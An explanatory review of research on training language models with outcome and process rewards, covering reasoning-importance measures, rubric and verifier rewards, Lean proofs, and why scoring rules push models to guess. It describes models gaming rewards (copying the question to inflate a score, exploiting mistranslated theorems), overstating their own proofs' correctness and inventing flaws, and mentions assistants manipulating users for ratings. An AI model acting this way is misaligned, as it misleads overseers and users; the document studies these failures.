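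Yu and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether the written reasoning matters to the answer at all. They define two measures. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) tests whether the model uses its trace. They cut the trace short after k tokens, make the model answer immediately and record p_k, the probability that it gives the same answer as it did after the full trace. For a trace of T tokens,

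CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution has two outcomes, giving that answer or not giving it. If the model gives its answer about the same probability at the start as at the end, CIR is close to 0.

For example, suppose a short trace has four cut points, where the probability of answering 12 is 10%, 10%, 50% and 95%. The divergences from the final value are 0.62, 0.62, 0.21 and 0 bits, so CIR is about 0.36. If the probabilities were instead 90%, 95%, 95% and 95%, CIR would be about 0.002, because the answer would be nearly settled before the reasoning began.

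Because CIR is an average over the whole trace, checking an answer after finding it lowers the score. If the model in the first example rechecked its work for 12 more cut points, with the probability still at 95%, CIR would fall from 0.36 to 0.09, even though the early steps mattered just as much. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found this pattern in reasoning models, which often settle on an answer well before their traces end and then continue with steps that leave its probability unchanged.

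Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether someone could recover the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the model's answer wherever it appears in the trace. They then have a second model, GPT-4o mini, follow the remaining text to an answer, once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if the two answers are the same, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the trace for the triangle question says to multiply 6 by 4 and halve the result. The second model can get 12 from that without seeing the question, so SR is 1. If the trace says only to apply the area formula, the second model needs the question to know the base and height, so SR is 0.

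Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is true. Deleting the answer from the triangle solution with the false formula leaves "6 × 4 =" and no mention of halving, so the second model would probably answer 24 both times, giving an SR of 1.

### What happened on 40 puzzles

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on 40 kinds of task from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. During training, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that began with low scores tended to end with low scores, so training on answers rarely made uninformative reasoning informative.

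Some of the resulting traces are almost empty. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, the trained model's whole trace was a remark that the player needs to solve the puzzle. A Llama model of similar size ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt. Someone checking for false steps would find none in either trace.

To test whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained more models to answer immediately, keeping everything else the same. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned scored about 5 percentage points lower than those that didn't. On tasks where either measure ended higher, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher. This is good evidence that the low CIR and SR scores reflect reasoning that didn't help, and not just how CIR treats rechecking. The model had learned to answer these low-CIR,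 low-SR puzzles directly, and the outcome reward did not encourage useful reasoning before the answer.

Models do need the trace for harder tasks. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a language model can do only a fixed number of sequential operations per token, so for a long enough calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. When they erased the traces of open reasoning models on MATH-500 and AIME problems, accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Models trained with GRPO showed the same pattern.

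Yu and colleagues found that both measures reliably rose only on puzzles where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Below that level, SR fell on 63% of tasks. Large accuracy gains may occur mainly where the model can't find the answer directly and has to learn to work it out. Larger accuracy gains went with larger gains in SR, but not clearly with larger gains in CIR.

Results for other models were broadly similar. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while a 7-billion-parameter model ended with a higher SR on more tasks, although its CIR was still near zero on some. All of these models are small, so it isn't clear whether a much larger one would abandon its reasoning on the same puzzles or would need harder puzzles before reasoning was worthwhile.

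### Two ways to make the reasoning matter

As a first remedy, Yu and colleagues showed the model examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They picked eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero, and had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write solutions as if teaching a student. They trained the small model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers, then trained it on the outcome reward as before.

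With no expert traces, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. Two or eight traces raised SR to between 0.45 and 0.5. With 64 traces, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65. Using 512 traces raised SR to about 0.75 but hardly changed CIR.

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without expert traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. So reasoning could help on these puzzles, but the model had stopped doing it because its own reasoning was too poor to beat a direct guess, much as a model can give up derivations that it often gets wrong. When the model started from expert traces, the same outcome reward preserved and improved its reasoning. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from knowledge picked up from o3-mini.

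In the second remedy, which needs no expert, Yu and colleagues added a multiple of each response's SR or CIR to its outcome reward. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. The extra reward did not reliably help on tasks where the model was almost never right initially.

A model could easily inflate its SR score by copying the question into its trace, because the second model would then have the question both times. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version, SR−, which also removes any restatement of the question. SR− rose too, so copying can't explain the whole improvement. SR scores from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini also agreed almost perfectly, so the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one judge, although OpenAI made both models.

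Some of the clearer traces were still incorrect. One puzzle asks how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. A model trained with the SR reward counted ten swaps for each of two possible patterns, then concluded that the minimum was −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". SR requires only that another model can follow the trace to its answer without seeing the question, and this trace meets that requirement.

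In *CRoS*, a different team (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both rewards on another small model, Gemma-3-4B. They trained it on two puzzles and tested it on five unfamiliar ones. Average accuracy was 41.8% with the outcome reward alone, 43.8% with SR added, and 34.2% with CIR added, which was below the model's 37.0% before training. CIR made the traces less informative and reduced exploration and self-correction. This fits its formula, which favours a trace that keeps the answer unlikely until the last moment and penalises any checking afterwards.

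*CRoS* proposes a reward that favours traces whose answer becomes less probable when their lines are shuffled. Accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles rose to 46.8%. This gain may not carry over to mathematics, where He and colleagues found that shuffling the sentences of a finished trace did not reduce accuracy.

### Why reasoning can still improve on average

These findings are compatible with the evidence from Wen and colleagues that outcome training makes sound reasoning more common. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training, whereas Yuan and colleagues annotated only trained models, so their 38% does not show whether false positives were more or less common before training. In the reweighting example from the previous section, sound reasoning rose from 20% to 43% of all responses, while the share of right answers with unsound reasoning stayed at 57%. The rise matters most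 when deciding whether to train on answers, and the 57% matters when deciding whether to trust a worked solution from the finished model.

Yu and colleagues did measure the same models before and after training, but they tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning. They used mostly puzzles that a model could learn to answer directly. When they repeated the training on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, their results were much closer to Wen and colleagues'. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

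Even there, the reasoning was not always valid, though the model depended on it more. Yu and colleagues print one of the longer traces that the model wrote after this training. The problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. That region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The model mistook it for a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) and got the same area, ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5.

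## Rewarding sound steps in mathematics

An outcome reward cannot correct a solution that mistakes a square for a triangle but still reaches the correct area of 4.5. A process reward could, if someone or something can judge the reasoning reliably and it is practical to do so for every solution the model writes in training. Mathematics is the natural place to try this because a step in a derivation is usually either valid or not.

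### History: the first comparisons

The first large comparisons date from 2022 and 2023. Their models are long out of date, but later papers still cite both.

Uesato and colleagues compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For outcome feedback, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on those that ended in the right number, and repeated this for several rounds. For process feedback, they trained it to imitate solutions written by people. The two models had similar error rates on final answers, 23.5% with outcome feedback and 22.3% with process feedback. But when the final answer was right, the outcome-trained model's solution contained a reasoning error 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the imitating model.

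Those error rates are rough because the annotators often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both annotators marked gives rates of 7.9% and 4.8%, while counting those that at least one marked gives 31.7% and 18.0%.

In one of the problems, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model calculated that he uses 6 a day. It then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

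Uesato and colleagues also trained two graders, one on human labels for each step and one only on whether the final answer was right. They then trained the imitating model further, using a grader to choose which text it should learn from. Reasoning errors fell to 3.8% with the step-trained grader and 3.4% with the answer-trained one. The answer-trained grader agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer itself. So even in 2022, the two kinds of supervision were not clearly separate, because a grader could learn to judge steps from answer labels alone.

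Lightman and colleagues reported a clearer advantage for process supervision in 2023, but their result is about graders, which they never used to train the policy. A fixed model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, the grader picked the one it scored highest, and a program checked that solution's final answer. The grader scored each solution by estimating the probability that each step was correct and multiplying the estimates. Five steps at 95% give a score of 0.77, and lowering one of them to 20% reduces the score to 0.16.

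When a process-trained grader chose the answers to a set of competition problems, 78.2% were right. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained grader. The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of label differed, and the process-trained graders still chose right answers more often.

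Choosing among finished solutions is a much easier test for a grader than training a policy, because the policy stays fixed and cannot learn which errors the grader misses. Lightman and colleagues also scored the chosen solutions by their final answers, so the 78.2% figure measures answer accuracy and may include solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### Where step judgements come from

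Lightman and colleagues' annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for doubtful cases such as a valid step that led nowhere useful. The grader learned only from the steps up to the first mistake. Stopping there simplified the comparison with outcome labels and kept the labelling effort similar for both methods.

A cheaper method, similar to Singh and colleagues', labels a step with the share of sampled continuations that reach the right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* points out that this method is flawed because a wrong step can still lead to the right answer. For example, a model that has just written "the area of a triangle is its base times its height" may notice the mistake and recover, and the false formula then gets a good label. A correct first step on a very hard problem can also get a bad label because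 the model never solves it.

The same paper proposes TIPS, a method that trains a grader by rewarding only its final verdicts. The grader reads a problem and a candidate solution, reasons about them in writing, labels each step valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on whether the solution succeeds. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if not. A grader that checks the steps carefully should reach the right verdict more often, so training should reinforce careful checking even though the step labels are not rewarded directly.

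The test was ProcessBench, in which a grader must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the grader does well on both flawed and sound solutions.

| Source of the labels | Grader | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People (Lightman and colleagues' data) | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 56.5 |
| Sampled continuations | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 28.9 |
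| Sampled continuations, with errors filtered out | Qwen3 Instruct, 4B | 61.7 |
| Sampled continuations and a stronger model | Qwen2.5-Math, 72B | 78.3 |
| Final verdicts, earlier method, 197,000 solutions | Qwen3 Instruct, 4B | 45.3 |
| Final verdicts, TIPS, 3,200 solutions | Qwen3 Instruct, 4B | 77.7 |
| Final verdicts, TIPS, 3,200 solutions | Qwen3 Thinking, 4B | 85.2 |

The graders have different base models, so the table doesn't fairly compare kinds of label, and it doesn't show that human labels are poor. Comparisons among the 4B Instruct models are fairer. That model scored 63.8 with no training, so TIPS added about 14 points. The Thinking model, which writes longer reasoning, went from 60.3 to 85.2. That beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 when they were simply asked to do the task (about 79 each), but is below o1-mini at 87.9.

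The written reasoning is essential. When the grader had to output its labels directly, the same training raised its score by only 0.7 points. The paper gives an information-theoretic explanation. Let Z be the grader's reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true verdict, R what the grader has computed before it starts to reason, and P_e the share of verdicts it gets wrong. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

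The left side is how much information the reasoning contains about which steps are correct. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the verdict before any reasoning, H_b(P_e) is a penalty for wrong verdicts, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty that would remain once the correct steps were known. For example, if the verdict starts as a coin toss (1 bit), the grader errs 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing the correct steps would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty, then the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps.

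False positives enlarge the last term. If solutions often reach right answers through bad steps, knowing which steps are bad reveals less about the verdict, and the guarantee weakens. Yet false positives are what a process reward most needs to catch. The method also depends on the starting model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, verdicts kept improving while the step labels improved and then worsened, apparently because the model had learned to predict failure without locating the error. Learning to find errors also did little to help the trained Thinking model choose among solutions. When it picked the best of eight, 73.3% of its choices had right answers, compared with 72.8% before training.

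### A marking scheme for each problem

Grading a solution is easier with criteria specific to the problem. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan and colleagues gave their grading model a marking scheme, or rubric, for every training problem. They built this "rubric reward model" in three phases.

First, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem. Its instructions included an example rubric for proving that four points form a square, with 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for calculating and verifying enough properties, and 3 for linking those properties to the conclusion. A student who proves only that the four sides are equal cannot get full marks, because the shape might be a rhombus. Rubrics had to accept any valid method and target the flaws that the annotators had found earlier, such as Miracle Steps. Yuan and colleagues dropped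 problems where Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference answer.

Second, Gemini marked many solutions against these rubrics, giving each solution a whole-number mark from 0 to 10. People checked 1,320 of the marks and judged 12 too high and 7 too low.

Third, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce Gemini's marks. They first trained it to imitate Gemini's written assessments, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − |predicted mark − Gemini's mark|/10. For example, the model received a reward of 0.7 for predicting 7 when Gemini had given 4.

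The finished grader then replaced the answer check in the policy's training. A solution with 4 marks out of 10 earned a reward of 0.4, so a right answer with poor reasoning no longer got full reward, and a good attempt with a wrong answer could earn some. Everything else was the same as for the outcome-trained model from the previous section.

On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024, which requires Gemini to approve the reasoning, rose from 26.7% with the outcome reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, and unchecked preconditions, such as dividing by x when x might be zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to longer solutions with more chances for mistakes.

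One example is the problem about reflecting a point, which the outcome-trained model had answered correctly by coincidence. The rubric-trained model solved it by showing that any two rounds return a point to where it started. It then made an arithmetic error in an optional final check, so its solution still counted as a false positive.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks that trained the grader and judged the final results, so the rubric-trained model might have scored well because it had learned to match Gemini's preferences. To test this, Yuan and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human annotators on 860 solutions that reached the right answer. Agreement was 88.1% overall, 88.4% for the rubric-trained model and 87.9% for the outcome-trained one. Gemini wrongly approved 8 flawed solutions from the outcome-trained model and only 1 from the rubric-trained model.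 Such errors would inflate the outcome-trained model's score, so bias towards the rubric-trained model probably doesn't explain its jump on AIME.

The human labels also contain a less flattering comparison, which the paper does not emphasise:

| Human verdicts on right answers | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 403 | 457 |
| With sound reasoning | 251 (62%) | 304 (67%) |
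| With flawed reasoning | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |

The rubric-trained model made a real gain, writing 21% more sound solutions. But it wrote just as many flawed ones, and the small difference between 62% and 67% could be due to chance. A reader therefore has little more reason to trust the working behind any one right answer from the rubric-trained model.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Verified Pass@1024 measures how many problems the model can solve soundly at least once, and rubric training seems to have greatly increased that number. Ordinary Pass@1024, which needs no judge, also rose, from about 58% to 84%. One likely reason is that partial marks let the model learn from hard problems on which it rarely reached the right answer.

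The fall in Miracle Steps deserves more caution. Yuan and colleagues excluded solutions to which Gemini had given full marks from this analysis, reasoning that a rubric could not have fixed them. But training pushes solutions towards full marks, so those with flaws that the rubrics overlook would tend to drop out of the count. The rubrics do overlook some flaws, since 17.6% of the solutions that the trained grader gave 10 out of 10 were false positives.

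It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from rubrics. The grader learned from marks given by Gemini, a far stronger model, and that might have helped even without rubrics. It detected false positives better than a general-purpose PRM and an untrained model given only a list of common flaws, but neither of those had learned from Gemini. The obvious control is to have Gemini score solutions without rubrics. Yuan and colleagues say this would have taken about 200 calls per problem and was too expensive, and they list the question as an open limitation.

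### When a program can check every step

The rubric experiment depends on the judgement of language models at every stage. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by generating word problems about zoos, schools and film festivals from graphs. Each node in a graph is a quantity, and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. Because the graph is known, a program can check every step of a solution. A step is right if the model computes the correct quantity from the correct earlier quantities and gets the correct value.

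They trained a very small model (100 million parameters) from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then used GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested the model on problems with up to 20. One reward mixed the two kinds of feedback:

R = αR_out + (1 − α)R_pv

R_out is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, R_pv is the share of required steps that are right, and α sets the balance. A stricter reward paid R_out only if every step was right, and otherwise nothing. With α = 0.2, the rewards for a problem with 12 required steps would be:

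| Solution | Outcome only | Mixed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 steps right, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 steps right, right answer | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 11 steps right, wrong answer | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |

The mixed reward scores a careful solution with a slip at the end higher than one that is right by luck, while the strict reward treats both as failures. In the earlier example, where 18 of 100 responses were sound and right and 24 were right by luck, GRPO with an outcome reward gave all 42 an advantage of +1.18. With the strict reward, the 18 would get +2.13 and the 24 would get −0.47. But fewer responses get a reward this way, and if no response in a group is sound throughout, the model learns nothing from that group.

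Zhang and colleagues counted a test solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, adding process checks to the reward raised Pass@1 by 4–5%. Weighting the outcome at 0.2 and the process at 0.8 gave the best balance between right answers and consistent reasoning. They report that the strict reward improved results substantially further. Errors in the structure of the reasoning, such as computing a quantity from the wrong inputs, became less common.

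This is the clearest evidence that rewarding sound steps produces more of them, because the result doesn't depend on trusting a grader. The conditions were artificial, though. The model was tiny, and each problem had one set of required steps, so a valid solution that used different steps would have failed. Some of the gain may also come from the model learning to write steps in a form the program could read.

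A cruder check of the steps can make reasoning worse even as it improves final answers. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 500-million-parameter model on GSM8K and rewarded it for the share of its steps whose numbers matched those in a reference solution. With this reward alone, the model answered 63.7% of test questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for a model rewarded only for its final answers. But when GPT-4o assessed the reasoning on 45 questions, it judged only 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions valid, compared with 40% for the other model. The step-rewarded model's solutions averaged about six steps longer than the reference and often contradicted themselves.

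A matching number is weak evidence that a step makes sense. Adding a little outcome reward helped. With 90% process reward and 10% outcome reward, 60% of traces were valid and accuracy was 61.1%. With the weights reversed, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than with outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once, and 45 questions is a small sample, so the exact ranking may not replicate.

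### Rewards for whole proofs

Many mathematical problems have no final number to check. When the task is to prove a statement, the derivation is the answer, so the usual outcome reward does not apply. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write such proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and used another model to grade them.

The marking model, or verifier, reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward was 1 − |its score − the human score|.

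A verifier can earn this reward even when its criticism is false. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case. A verifier that gives it 0.5 for a nonexistent algebra mistake still earns the full reward, just as a policy can reach the right number through a false formula. TIPS rewards its grader only for verdicts and relies on good checking to produce them. Shao and colleagues thought the risk of invented flaws was too great, so they added a second check.

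They trained another model, the meta-verifier, to read the verifier's report and judge whether the problems in it were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgement, so a right score with invented reasons earned little or nothing. The meta-verifier's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. A second model can usefully supervise the first because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

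The model that writes the proofs has a bad habit of its own. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-assigned score) × (quality of its self-assessment)

The response must also follow the required format. A failed proof that the model presents as perfect earns 0. If the model instead scores the proof 0 and correctly explains what is wrong, it earns 0.24. A proof worth 0.5 earns up to 0.62 with an honest assessment and at most 0.50 if the model claims it is perfect. Only a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing problems before submitting.

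As the model improves, its mistakes get subtler and the verifier starts to miss them. Shao and colleagues therefore had the verifier examine each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every error the verifier reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of these errors, the proof took the lowest score that the verifier had given it. If it confirmed none, the proof scored 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced human ones.

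The trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Human experts, rather than the verifier, graded these proofs. Reaching these scores took a great deal of computation after training. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The scores show that this kind of training can produce rigorous proofs, but not how much the reward contributed, because there was no comparison with an outcome-trained version of the same model.

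### Proofs in a formal language

A verifier that checks proofs written in prose can make mistakes, even if it checks each proof many times. Formal proof languages such as Lean remove that risk. In these languages, the theorem and its proof are both code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or an earlier result.

Lean rejects proofs with several of the flaws described in the previous section. A proof that n² + n is even for every n can't stop after trying 1, 2 and 3, because three cases do not establish the general statement. To cancel x from both sides of an equation, the author must prove that x is not zero, because the cancellation rule requires it. Lean also rejects a Miracle Step, because it leaves a gap in the proof.

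A developer can therefore train a model with a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. This is technically an outcome reward, since Lean checks only the model's final submission. But that submission is the whole derivation, so Lean checks every step. The triangle solution with two errors that cancel would get a reward of 0. The model's reasoning trace before the proof remains unchecked and may still be full of false starts and false claims, but that matters less than usual because nobody has to rely on it.

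People can accept a formal proof without trusting the model that wrote it or following its reasoning, as long as they trust the checker and make sure that the theorem in the file is the one they meant to prove. People always have to verify the theorem statement themselves, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A model in training could earn rewards by exploiting a careless translation of the problem.

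Most subjects have no equivalent of formal proof checking, which works when someone can state a claim exactly and its truth follows from agreed premises by fixed rules. Some software qualifies because a developer can prove that a program meets a specification, but someone has to write the specification first. The axioms of a medical diagnosis or a legal argument are hard to identify. Logic alone is not enough to check even plain facts. A checker could confirm that a conclusion follows from a date, but it would need outside evidence to detect that the date was wrong.

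Softer kinds of process reward may apply to more fields, though the evidence for them also comes mostly from mathematics. OpenAI presented Lightman and colleagues' findings in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) and cautioned that nobody knew how far they would extend to other fields. Uesato and colleagues had already argued that mathematics suits outcome rewards unusually well, because a wrong step normally leads to a wrong answer. In other kinds of tasks, a bad step can improve the score. For instance, an assistant rewarded for users' satisfaction ratings may do better by manipulating users than by helping them.

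## Why guessing pays more than admitting uncertainty

Confident guessing is easier to reduce than unsound reasoning, because much of the incentive to guess comes from how an outcome reward scores the final answer "I don't know".

### What a guess is worth

Under the usual outcome reward, a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including an abstention, scores 0. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the model has any chance of being right, however small.

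In the triangle example, where two of eight responses were right, an "I don't know" would have got the same advantage as a wrong answer, −0.58. Guessing can earn a higher average advantage than abstaining even when most guesses are wrong. Suppose four of the eight responses to an obscure question name a date, one of them correctly, and the other four abstain. The right response gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. The four guesses therefore average +0.38, while the four abstentions average −0.38.

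On a question that the model never gets right, every advantage is zero, so GRPO neither penalises nor rewards abstaining. But the model learns to always answer on other questions, and that habit will probably carry over to this one.

Some exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. If an error costs λ and an abstention still earns 0, a guess is worth

p − λ(1 − p)

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and abstaining scores 0, a model with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p) when it answers. This is positive only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds that threshold. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 40% confident has an expected score of 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Without the penalty, the same guess would have an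 expected score of 0.4.

Rewarding abstentions has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, the threshold is again 75%. The two schemes are identical for GRPO, because adding 3 to the scores 1, 0 and −3 and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0, and the advantage formula cancels both changes.

### The same incentive in benchmarks

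The best-known version of this argument is about tests, not training rewards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published it in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), after a 2025 version called *Why language models hallucinate*. They make one claim about pretraining and a separate one about evaluation.

The first claim is that a model fresh from pretraining, which teaches it to predict the next word of a large body of text, will produce some falsehoods even if everything in that text was true. Any such model can double as a judge of statements, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. If it is a poor judge, it must also be an unreliable writer:

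error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the judge is wrong on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements the model might plausibly produce, and δ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is small too. No pattern lets the model work out a birthday it has never seen, so the misclassification rate is high. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

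This doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished model, since a model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors. The second claim is that later training hasn't removed the problem because benchmarks favor guessing over admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose data, algorithms and models, which gives models that guess an edge.

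Two OpenAI models illustrate this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 63.2%. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt told the models that errors carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% right compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

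The arithmetic of guessing is the same for a benchmark and a training reward that score answers the same way. However, the evidence from Kalai and colleagues is about benchmarks, and they did not train any models. A better benchmark would change a model's behaviour only if developers responded to it.

They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. The 2025 version notes that several human exams, including the AMC contests and older versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers and told candidates so. A model given the penalty can guess when wrong answers lose no points and abstain when they lose many.

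To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues used a simple check for hallucination on four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. These are the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. (The error and abstention figures follow from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by a point or two.)

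| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use it.

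With the penalty stated, the check improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The results at 1, 3 and 9 are a fairer test of abstention than the result at 0, where abstaining has no benefit because errors aren't penalized. At 0, Kalai and colleagues used a different method, in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

Stating a penalty also helped without the check. When each error lost 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 if the prompt mentioned the penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. Models evidently respond to a stated penalty but still guess too often. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state one.

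### What training does to refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide direct evidence about training in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They built a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) by using OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition problems unanswerable. The model could delete a key condition, make one ambiguous, add an impossible one, ask about something the problem never mentioned, or remove the question.

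In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers beginning with 1 and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the solver must find the erased number. Without the words "beginning with 1", many answers are possible. Given that version, a model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues trained four small open models on about 40,000 ordinary competition problems, using PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Every prompt invited the model to write "I don't know" when appropriate, but that response never earned a reward because all the training problems had answers. The models seldom refused unanswerable questions before training, and almost never did afterwards. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP, a separate set of unanswerable word problems, fell from 30% to 8%.

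They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. On those, "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. On ordinary problems, only the right answer earned 1, as before. The table compares ordinary training with the 10% mix. SelfAware is a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are.

| Model | Refused, UMWP | Refused, SelfAware | Right, MATH-500 | Right, AMC 2023 |
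|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

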